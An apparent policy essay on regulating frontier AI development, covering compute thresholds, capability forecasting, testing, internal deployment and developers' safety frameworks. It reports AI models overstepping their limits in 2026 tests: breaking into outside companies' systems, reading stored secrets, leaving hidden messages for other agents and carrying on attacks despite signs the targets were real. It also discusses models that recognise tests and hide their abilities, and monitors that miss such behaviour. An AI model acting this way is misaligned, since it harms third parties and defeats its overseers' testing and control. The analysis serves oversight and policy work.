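Users can also get more from a model by using more computation on each task. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a piece of software in 5% of its attempts, and the user can check automatically whether an attack works. If the attempts are independent, fifty of them have a 92% chance of producing at least one working attack. The developer may not have set a budget for post-training when it applies for approval, and it can't know how much computation its customers will use. To forecast the model's capabilities honestly, it would have to state its assumptions about both or give a very wide range.

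Computation has also become a worse guide because Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. This figure includes post-training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. One reply in the thread points out that the strongest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of the models.

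Even so, the disclosure is a problem for laws with a threshold of 10²⁶, such as *Certified Safe* and the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have missed most of these models unless some other trigger applied. Belfield defended computation as a stand-in for danger because people often learn of a model's abilities only after its training or deployment. He also warned that large improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for his scheme. An authority could lower the threshold to 10²⁵, the level the European Union uses, but it would then have more runs to examine.

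### How well people have forecast test scores

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, compared his earlier predictions with the results (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In August 2025, he had estimated that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most forecasters, but he reports that the best score was already 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. He also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, and models reached 53% by the end of 2025.

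Researchers in the field have been much further off. A survey in December 2024 asked more than 1,000 of them when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that its AI had found to one of those problems.

Forecasts sometimes succeed. Todd predicted that by the end of 2026 models would complete tasks that take a skilled person about six hours, with an 80% success rate, and progress appears to be on track for that. He also identified two mistakes in his early forecasts. He had been unsure whether the faster trend of 2024 would last, and he had treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as small, when it may take as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. His forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes.

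The forecasts in a good licence application would probably be more accurate than Todd's. He was predicting the best score by any developer, in forecasts he describes as rushed, whereas an applicant knows its own methods and can test its small models. But the applicant might have to forecast over a similar period. Todd's FrontierMath forecast covered 16 months, and the developer in the invented case would have to cover its training run, its post-training and the 12 months before it published the weights.

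Anderljung and colleagues suggest making forecasting easier by avoiding large jumps in ability between generations. An authority could approve a run no more than three times as large as the last one it had examined. That would shorten the extrapolation needed to predict loss from computation, but it would not reduce the risk of a surprise in post-training.

### What tests of a finished model add

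To find out how much a model would help with a biological weapon, testers can ask novices to work through a harmless simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes such a trial. Testers can't run it before the model exists. An applicant could run it on its previous model and extrapolate, but that model may lack the ability that makes the next one dangerous.

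Testing the real model can still miss dangerous abilities. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about the release of the model of that name, argues that testers with shallow access may fail to draw out abilities that users later find, because users have far more time and will have better techniques. The remedy is to give testers more time and a version of the model without its safeguards.

Tests can also become too easy. Developers justify deployment partly by showing that a model's abilities are below some limit, and *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that few tests can still show this. When a model scores 94% on a test, its testers learn that it is at least very good, but they learn little about the upper limit of its ability.

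Even extensive access to a developer's internal information doesn't remove the uncertainty. METR had such access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers of the public version can't properly check the report's conclusions.

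A harder problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. Good behaviour in the test is then weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, and a low score may mean the model didn't use its full ability. A pass is therefore less informative than a fail, because a model may pass by hiding an ability, whereas a fail shows that it has the ability. In the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects models to become more aware of tests and some of today's main auditing methods to work less well.

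The earlier example of an uncertain project shows how good the tests need to be. The model was worth 20 billion, cost 5 billion to train, and had an even chance of causing 4 billion or 30 billion in harm. Suppose the tests always pass the safer kind of model and detect the dangerous kind with probability *d*. The average gain from training the model, testing it and selling it if it passes is then 5*d* − 2 billion. That beats refusing the run if the tests detect more than 40% of dangerous models, which is a low standard. But a model that hides its abilities lowers *d*, and if dangerous models are better at hiding, tests that work well on ordinary models could still detect less than 40% of dangerous ones.

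### Conditions that depend on measured results

Before training, the authority can approve a plan on terms that depend on later measurements, as in the best version of the first view. That way it doesn't have to either trust a forecast or postpone every decision. Developers' own safety policies already contain terms of this kind. Pachocki's proposal would add others, with developers agreeing not to cross limits based on loss and other measurements until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone.

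For the $5 billion application, the authority might attach this condition to publication:

> An independent laboratory will recruit 100 people with no training in biology for a harmless simulation of the main steps in making a pathogen. Half will use the model, with its safeguards removed, and half will use only the internet. If the model raises the success rate by more than 10 percentage points, the developer will not release the weights.

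The result depends partly on luck. Suppose 10% of people succeed without the model and 25% would succeed with it, so the true increase is 15 points. With 50 people in each group, the measured increase will fall within the 10-point limit about 30% of the time, which would allow the developer to publish. With 500 in each group, that happens about 2% of the time. Keeping the small trial and lowering the limit to 5 points would cost less than running the larger trial, and would reduce the chance of wrongly passing the model to about 9%. A model that gave no help would then fail about one time in five, but wrongly refusing publication loses fairly little, because publication is worth only 2 on the earlier figures.

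The trial could also measure the wrong thing, because a model that does little for novices might greatly help a trained biologist. And the result shows only what people could do with the model during the trial, whereas people will be able to use the published weights for years afterward, with better tools.

For the hosted service, the authority might use the forecast loss of 0.80:

> If the finished model's loss on a text chosen by the authority is below 0.78, the approval for the hosted service lapses and the developer must apply again.

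This limit would be easy to check and would catch a run that went much better than planned, but it would miss every gain from reinforcement learning. A similar limit of 0.88 on OpenAI's measure would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. It could also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more likely to produce models that don't behave as their developers intended. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

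A developer could also make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to some tokens that occur. That trick would be obvious, but there are probably subtler ones, so Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data and to try further training that might bring out hidden abilities.

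Some disputes would arise in good faith. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token without making the model better. The authority could measure loss per character instead, but it would also need a rule for developers who stop training on next-token prediction. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on loss would be better than no limit, if a reasonable third party settled such questions. They also warn that a developer held below a limit can keep improving its methods and then catch up quickly when the limit is relaxed.

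The condition would work better with a combined capability score, measured after post-training. GPT-4.5 would have stayed within a limit of 145 on Anthropic's scale, but o3 would have exceeded it. The authority would have to repeat the measurement whenever further training changed the model substantially, and allow the model plenty of computation during the test. But an average over many skills can hide a dangerous skill. Kaplan would add direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the companies to check the results.

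The authority could reserve a power to reopen the approval if the model turns out to have dangerous abilities that the authority's tests did not cover. The lenders could accept an open-ended power to block publication of the weights, because publication accounts for 2 billion of the 20 billion that the developer hopes to earn. A similar power over the hosted service and fine-tuning would put the other 18 billion at risk, so the lenders would want the grounds for using it written down before they lent anything.

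## How dangerous a trained model is before outsiders can use it

Testing a finished model gives an authority better evidence than any forecast, but the developer has to build the model first and keep it during the tests. METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing before release suits products that mainly endanger their buyers, whereas a powerful model can endanger the public as soon as its developer has it. Someone might steal the weights, the model might do things its developer never intended, or people inside the company might misuse it. If these dangers are large, requiring approval only at release is too late to prevent them.

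### Stolen weights

The best-known leaks of model weights happened after the developer had shared them with outsiders. In February 2023 Meta began sending its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither case shows that a thief can take an unreleased frontier model from its developer. There is little public evidence on whether this can happen, partly because a thief has no reason to announce a theft and the developer may not notice it.

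There is better evidence that a developer's internal defences can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's own models got out of a test environment and into other parts of the company's network. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the models read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. An outside thief would have found it harder to get in, since these models were already running on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI has since tightened access to its weights.

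How much an early theft matters depends on how the developer planned to release the model. If it planned to publish the weights after a year, the thief gains a head start. If it planned only a hosted service, the thief gains the access that open release would have given everyone, without any authority having approved it. Suppose the chance of theft is 0.5% a month, the model spends six months in further training, testing and internal use before launch, and a theft would cause a harm of 60 billion. The chance of theft in those six months is about 3%, so the expected harm is about 1.8 billion. A review at release would come too late to prevent this harm, but a training approval could require good security from the first checkpoint.

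### Models that got out during tests

In 2026, four developers disclosed that their models had entered outsiders' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the main accounts of their own cases. Anthropic's are *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a longer assessment published in September, and OpenAI's is *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) covers Google's case, and *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives the dates for Meta's.

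| Model | Stage | What went wrong | Approval that would have applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 | Unfinished model, January | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Training approval |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Tests of the kind run before release | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, and deleted records | Training approval, if its conditions lasted through testing |
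| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Same | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed | Same |
| Anthropic, research model | Internal only | Broke into a company's application, then stopped on realising it was real | Same; a deployment approval might never arise |
| Google, a Gemini model | Tests before deployment, May | Entered three companies' systems | Training approval, if its conditions lasted through testing |
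| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Test date unpublished; on sale from 9 July | Altered an outside company's internal systems | Training approval or deployment approval, depending on the date |
| OpenAI, research model | Training and testing; never meant for release | Broke into Hugging Face | Training approval |

The Anthropic, Google and Meta incidents had a common cause. An outside testing company, Irregular, ran exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company, and the test machines had mistakenly been given access to the real internet. The developers had also switched off some of the safeguards that protect customers to measure what the models could do. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google found no damage and did not regard its model's behaviour as misalignment.

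Anthropic took a similar view of its own cases on 30 July, describing them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, but it had changed its mind by September. Mythos 5 had repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed a problem this serious.

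A tester's mistake played a smaller part in OpenAI's incident, because its models found their own way past the controls and had begun to do so during training. On 12 May an agent left a message for other agents in a shared system where they weren't supposed to communicate. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed around then. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. In July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI connected its models to the intrusion on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

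The US government's release review could not have caught this intrusion. The government cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on about 8 July, the day OpenAI's research agents regained internet access. A research model that OpenAI had no plans to sell carried out most of the intrusion. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, with fewer safeguards than customers' versions have, so even a model that has passed a release review can be more dangerous inside the company than outside it.

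Requiring more tests before deployment could make this problem worse, since most of the damage happened during the kind of tests a deployment authority would demand. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its cyber tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for these tests. An authority that asks for a test should therefore also set rules for containing the model during it. In a letter to Meta, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned how the company decides who may authorise weaker safeguards for an evaluation.

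Ordinary internal use may be less risky than the runs in these incidents, where the models had instructions to attack something. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely without those instructions. Its first search found only six harmful runs among 141,006. The company found the January case in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. But developers do so many runs that rare failures will recur, and the next one may do more damage.

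Some of the remedies look cheap next to a $5 billion run. OpenAI found that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, but nobody had applied such monitoring to these evaluations. Monitoring has limits, though. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning would have led it to classify the systems as simulated.

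An authority also can't count on victims to report these events. The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told all the companies in late July, yet Google confirmed its May incidents only on 18 September. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated OpenAI's case independently, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026), which excluded the missed warnings in May and June.

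### Use inside the company

In August, Anthropic disclosed that it was heavily using an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. A deployment approval might therefore never cover a model like Model 2.

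Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, describes the dangers of unreleased models in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. A company could use its model to speed up AI research, then use the resulting better model to speed it up further, and get far ahead of what outsiders know about. Models with hidden aims would then be helping to build their successors. Even if the models obeyed, a few executives could gain a great deal of power without anyone outside noticing. Apollo recommends that companies control what internal models may do and who may use them, give an internal board oversight of these decisions, and share key information with governments.

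A model that speeds up AI research affects the timing of approval even if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a successor would normally take 12 months to develop and the new model doubles the pace. If the company uses the model internally for six months before submitting it for release, the successor will be ready by the time the authority begins its review. METR's October assessment of Anthropic offers several plausible readings of the evidence, so the size of the speed-up remains in real doubt.

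There is less public evidence of deliberate misuse by employees than of theft or accidents in testing. It is plausible, though, because staff may have access to versions that don't refuse dangerous requests, and a company may monitor its own people less than its customers. The usual remedies, logging use and limiting who can use the least restricted versions, are fairly cheap and would also help detect a model acting on its own.

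*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe they can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal is to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

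OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic addressed the proposal itself, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models, and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. The sources are anonymous and Mills gives no test results, so outsiders can't judge how dangerous the models are. But OpenAI's July incident makes the claim about containment believable.

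AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues against holding models back, warning that a large gap between internal and public models leaves society less time to understand and react to new abilities, and concentrates those abilities in fewer hands. Strict rules on release with no rules on internal use would widen that gap, because a company could still gain from its best model by using it internally.

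### European and Californian law

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act begin when a model reaches the market, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before then. The Next Web points out that the duty to report serious incidents may therefore not cover the research model behind the Hugging Face intrusion. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that an unreleased model is outside the Act.

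The Act's preamble gives some support to that warning. It excludes a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a commercial service, or produces training data for the next commercial model, might well count as essential. Anthropic's Model 2 would be a stronger candidate than OpenAI's research model, which was mainly the subject of experiments. A preamble guides interpretation but doesn't create duties by itself, so the question remains open until the Commission or a court settles it.

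California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks from using their frontier models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not require developers to get approval before using a model internally.

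The events of 2026 exposed two gaps in the Californian law. First, it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which excludes most of the Claude models released in 2026, according to Kaplan's account of Anthropic's training runs. Second, most of the incidents that developers must report either cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, or involve a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Anthropic found no attempts at concealment in its four cases, so it probably had no duty to report them. The proposed federal AI Kill Switch Act would have a similar gap because its reporting duty excludes events during structured testing, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

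### Whether internal use needs its own approval

For testing, adding conditions to the training approval would do more good than requiring a new approval. OpenAI's agents reached the internet during training, before anyone would have applied to use the model for ordinary work. The conditions could require isolated test systems, constant monitoring, a named person with the power to stop a run, and prompt reports to the authority. In *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, Linch suggests outside auditors for all internal deployments and mandatory logs for untested models. A government that doesn't require approval for training could impose the same duties by general law, but it would need another way to find out which runs to inspect.

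Using the model for the company's own work should require a separate approval, at least when the model is much more capable than its predecessors. By then there are test results that nobody had when the authority approved the training run, and they are relevant to how much access the model should have to the company's code, computers and research. Requiring approval for every checkpoint would be unworkable for a developer that trains many exploratory versions. It would be better to require it, as annawang proposes, when a model is substantially more capable than the last one that went through the process. That would also weaken the incentive to keep a dangerous model in-house to avoid review.

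The delay would have to be short. The service in the $5 billion example earns about $1 billion a month, so a 10-day wait that pushed back the launch would cost about $0.33 billion. That would be worth it if the wait cut the chance of a $60 billion harm by a little over half a percentage point. A 90-day wait would have to cut the chance by five percentage points, which is hard to justify unless the tests have already found something alarming. annawang's proposal of a 10-day wait that might later rise to 90 fits these figures fairly well if the longer waits apply only to the more dangerous models.

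Enforcement would be the weak point, because a company could call almost any internal work a test. Inspectors would need to see which systems the model could access and how its output was used. If the company put code the model wrote into its products, or trained a successor on data the model generated, it was using the model and should have had approval.

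## Developers' separate thresholds for development and deployment as a model for regulation

Several developers have written their own rules for deciding separately whether to continue developing a model and whether to release it. They test new models for dangerous abilities, and if the results reach a set threshold, they must add safeguards before release or, at some companies, before further development. A legislature could copy these rules instead of inventing its own, but it would have to change who sets the thresholds and who applies them.

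### The five frameworks

OpenAI separates decisions about development and deployment most clearly. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology or cyberattack needs safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. An internal group advises and management decides, according to The Decoder. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching the critical levels, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

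Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has a similar pair of levels. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) instead sets separate duties for each dangerous ability to secure the weights and to prevent misuse after release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists dangerous abilities and the protections the company plans for each, and mostly treats training and release together. SpaceXAI, whose framework still carries the name xAI, applies one test to everything, promising to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable (xAI, 2026).

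| Framework | Trigger before deployment | Trigger during development | Who decides | Internal use | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High capability | Critical capability | Management, with advice from an internal group | Yes | Publication can require a new assessment |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Four thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons | The same four, but a promise to delay only in certain competitive situations | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a trust | Yes, for models with much greater risks of sabotage or automated research | No rule |
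| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | A "critical" level or a lower "tracked" one | The same levels require security for the weights | An unnamed "governance function" | High-risk uses, for automated research and misalignment only | Yes, with an exception to the security rule |
| Meta, April 2026 | High risk | Critical risk | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Yes | Yes, with tests after fine-tuning |
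| xAI, June 2026 | Unacceptable risk | Unacceptable risk | Nobody named | Yes | No specific rule |

### One biological result at Google and Meta

Suppose the $5 billion run produces a model that can significantly help a small group with modest skills and little money make a known biological weapon. Google and Meta would both treat this as serious, but their requirements would differ.

Google would begin with early warning evaluations. If the model crossed an alert level, Google would investigate further and decide whether it had reached the critical level, meaning its help could add to expected harm "at severe scale". Meta would test a version without safeguards, and its Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk would probably rate the model's risk high. The companies would disagree about a model that helped only a rich team of experts, for example to make a mild pathogen more dangerous.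 Meta lists that case, but Google's biological threshold covers only people with low to medium resources, so the model would not reach it.

Google and Meta could also disagree about what happens before release. Google's staff could use the model and continue developing it without special safeguards against biological misuse, as long as the weights were secure enough. Google DeepMind considers background checks and access limits sufficient protection against misuse by its own employees. Meta would assess whether the model could contribute to an attack before release, for instance if someone stole it or an employee misused it. If so, Meta would rate it critical and continue development only once safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. Even for a critical model, Meta promises to protect the weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

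Both companies would require safeguards before offering the model as a hosted service. Google would write a safety case and judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable. It could take into account that a rival already offered an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little danger. Meta would have to reduce the risk to moderate. Its example of meeting that standard is a model that refuses or safely answers at least 80% of requests on a biological weapons test, and at least 40% when people use common techniques to get around refusals. An outsider could check those numbers, but 40% is lenient. If each attempt has an independent 60% chance of getting through, someone who tries three times has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once.

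The answers differ again if the developer wants to publish the weights. Meta would train the model further on biology before testing it, and would assume that attackers could fine-tune it. Meta would therefore give little credit to refusals that fine-tuning can remove, and would probably have to keep the weights private. Google could set aside its rule on securing the weights if it judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks.

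An authority that told developers to follow their own frameworks would therefore be enforcing different laws at different companies.

### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best-documented case of a developer slowing down after a model reached a threshold. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as Critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule this out for Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It didn't wait for a firm result before pausing internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security rules, and did so immediately.

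When OpenAI tested Astra further, the model scored 100% at writing attacks for known flaws in one test. OpenAI worried that it had seen the answers in training, so the company built another test from 20 newer flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected web browser and ran commands on the computer. Based on these results, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classed Astra on 1 September as the company's first Critical model and initially limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes the later broad release with stronger protections.

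The threshold was not the only reason for the delay. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, and it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and Astra's test results as reasons for slowing down. It is hard to know whether OpenAI would have slowed down over the test results alone, without the public embarrassment of the break-in a few weeks earlier.

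A two-week delay looks affordable, since on the earlier figures it would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a $60 billion harm by a little under one percentage point. OpenAI's new monitoring adds a continuing expense because it uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors.

Regulators should copy how OpenAI handled uncertainty. The company acted as soon as it couldn't rule out the higher level, so a slow or inconclusive test wasn't a reason to carry on. Meta has a similar rule for cyberattacks, treating a model that does well on simple tests as high risk until it has taken harder ones. Anthropic did much the same in May 2025, when it applied stricter protections against biological misuse to Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed them.

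In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming difficult and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised.

### How the commitments have changed

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the policies of 12 companies and found conditions for halting development in eight of them, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic and Meta have since loosened theirs.

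Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the unconditional version of that promise in February 2026. It now promises to delay only for a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Even then, it promises to delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if every competitor with such a model has strong protections and Anthropic's are weaker.

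Anthropic said that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. The company can still choose to pause at other times. In exchange for the weaker promise, it took on new duties to explain itself, and it now publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that only its staff can use.

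GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* raises the concern that other companies will weaken their own policies in response. Two months later, Meta weakened its policy in some ways and strengthened it in others. It changed its instruction for critical models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". But it also lowered the bar for these ratings, so that a model now needs only to contribute substantially to a catastrophe rather than be essential to one. Meta also added loss of control to the dangers it tests for and named the officials responsible. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version "more rigorous", which fairly describes the testing but not the response to a bad result.

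Google tightened its framework the same month. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the company added the lower tracked levels to respond to some dangers earlier, and raised its security standard for models that people could misuse.

OpenAI had made its main changes in April 2025. It had previously promised not to release any model that presented more than a medium risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the revision allowed OpenAI to release a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and to consider releasing a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them. A critical forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the framework's greater attention to misaligned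 models inside the company, but argued that it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI doesn't say how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

Small revisions to a developer's policy can also matter. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months for the sensible reason that the short deadline had led to rushed tests. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied its stricter security standard, it dropped the requirement that the standard stop sophisticated insiders from stealing model weights. It said the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk. Both explanations may be right, but Anthropic could resolve a breach of its own policy by rewriting the policy, which a company couldn't do with a licence condition.

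The clauses about rivals are a bigger weakness. In the $5 billion example, publishing the weights brings a gain of $2 billion and an expected harm of $10 billion. If another company has already published an equally capable model, most people who want to misuse such a model now have one. A second publication might then add only $1 billion of harm, so a company that counts only the added harm would publish. An authority with power over both companies would have refused the first publication, but if the first company was abroad, the authority would face the same choice as the second company.

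### What lawmakers have taken from the frameworks

California made the frameworks compulsory for large developers but did not set their thresholds. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill in 2024 and then convened an expert group, whose work preceded the new law, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). He signed SB 53 in September 2025, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes. The law requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes, but the developer may lower a threshold if it publishes the change and its reasons.

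Developers can follow the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter is structured much like the companies' frameworks, with named dangers, tests, and a decision about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. xAI's framework shows how little this can require in practice. It uses the Code's four categories of risk (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation) and adopts the Code's rule that a developer must find the risks acceptable before it develops, sells or uses a model. But xAI gives no numerical limits, so an outsider can't predict which test result would make the company stop.

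Legal duties can still prevent a company from dropping a whole category of risk. In 2025 OpenAI removed manipulation from its framework and said it would handle the problem through its terms of service and monitoring. A year later it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets the Californian law and the European Code and includes a section on harmful manipulation. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its own policy. Companies can therefore keep revising their voluntary promises while a narrower set of legal duties stays in place.

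### What a regulator would have to change

The frameworks would save a regulator a lot of work. Companies have spent several years testing for the categories of danger the frameworks define, and their employees already know how to run the tests. The frameworks also provide a workable distinction between results that block release and results that restrict development.

The authority would need to set the levels itself. It should probably define the amount of danger in a rule that is hard to change and list the tests in a document that it can update quickly. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in 2024 because the best ones changed too often for even its own board to approve each change. Levels for biological weapons and cyberattack are closer to ready than levels for automated AI research. Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated research twice since February 2026 and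 admits that it is difficult to define. Its threshold is based on a doubling in the pace of AI progress, while Meta's is based partly on whether models master new tests in several fields within six months of the tests' publication.

Somebody outside the company would have to measure the results, or at least repeat some of the measurements. Anthropic goes furthest towards this, but it doesn't always require an outside review. It requires one only when a risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information, or when its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to anyone there, and a regulator could adopt those rules unchanged. But the reviewers have 30 days to comment and can't block anything.

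The authority would also need the power to refuse, because the people who make the final decision at all five companies work for a business that loses money when they say no. The $5 billion developer's training approval could require the company to tell the authority as soon as it can't rule out that its model has reached the development-level threshold, and to stop any work that lacks the required security. OpenAI did roughly this with Astra, but it also decided for itself that its safeguards were good enough to restart the large run on 28 August, a decision the authority would make under a licence.

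## When to decide whether the weights may be published

Publishing the weights is the only step in the $5 billion plan that nobody can undo. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. It could not replace everyone's copies of gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it published that model's weights in August. People were soon downloading the model more than 3 million times a month.

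An authority that approves the training run can make the developer promise never to publish the weights, accept a promise to publish them, or leave the question open until somebody has tested the finished model.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous once published. Publishing a safe model brings a benefit of 10 (in billions, as before), and publishing a dangerous one does a harm of 200. Suppose also that tests on the finished model would clear 90% of safe models and catch 80% of dangerous ones.

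| Decision | Calculation | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to publish | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = 9 − 20 | −11 |
| Promise to withhold | Nothing gained or lost | 0 |
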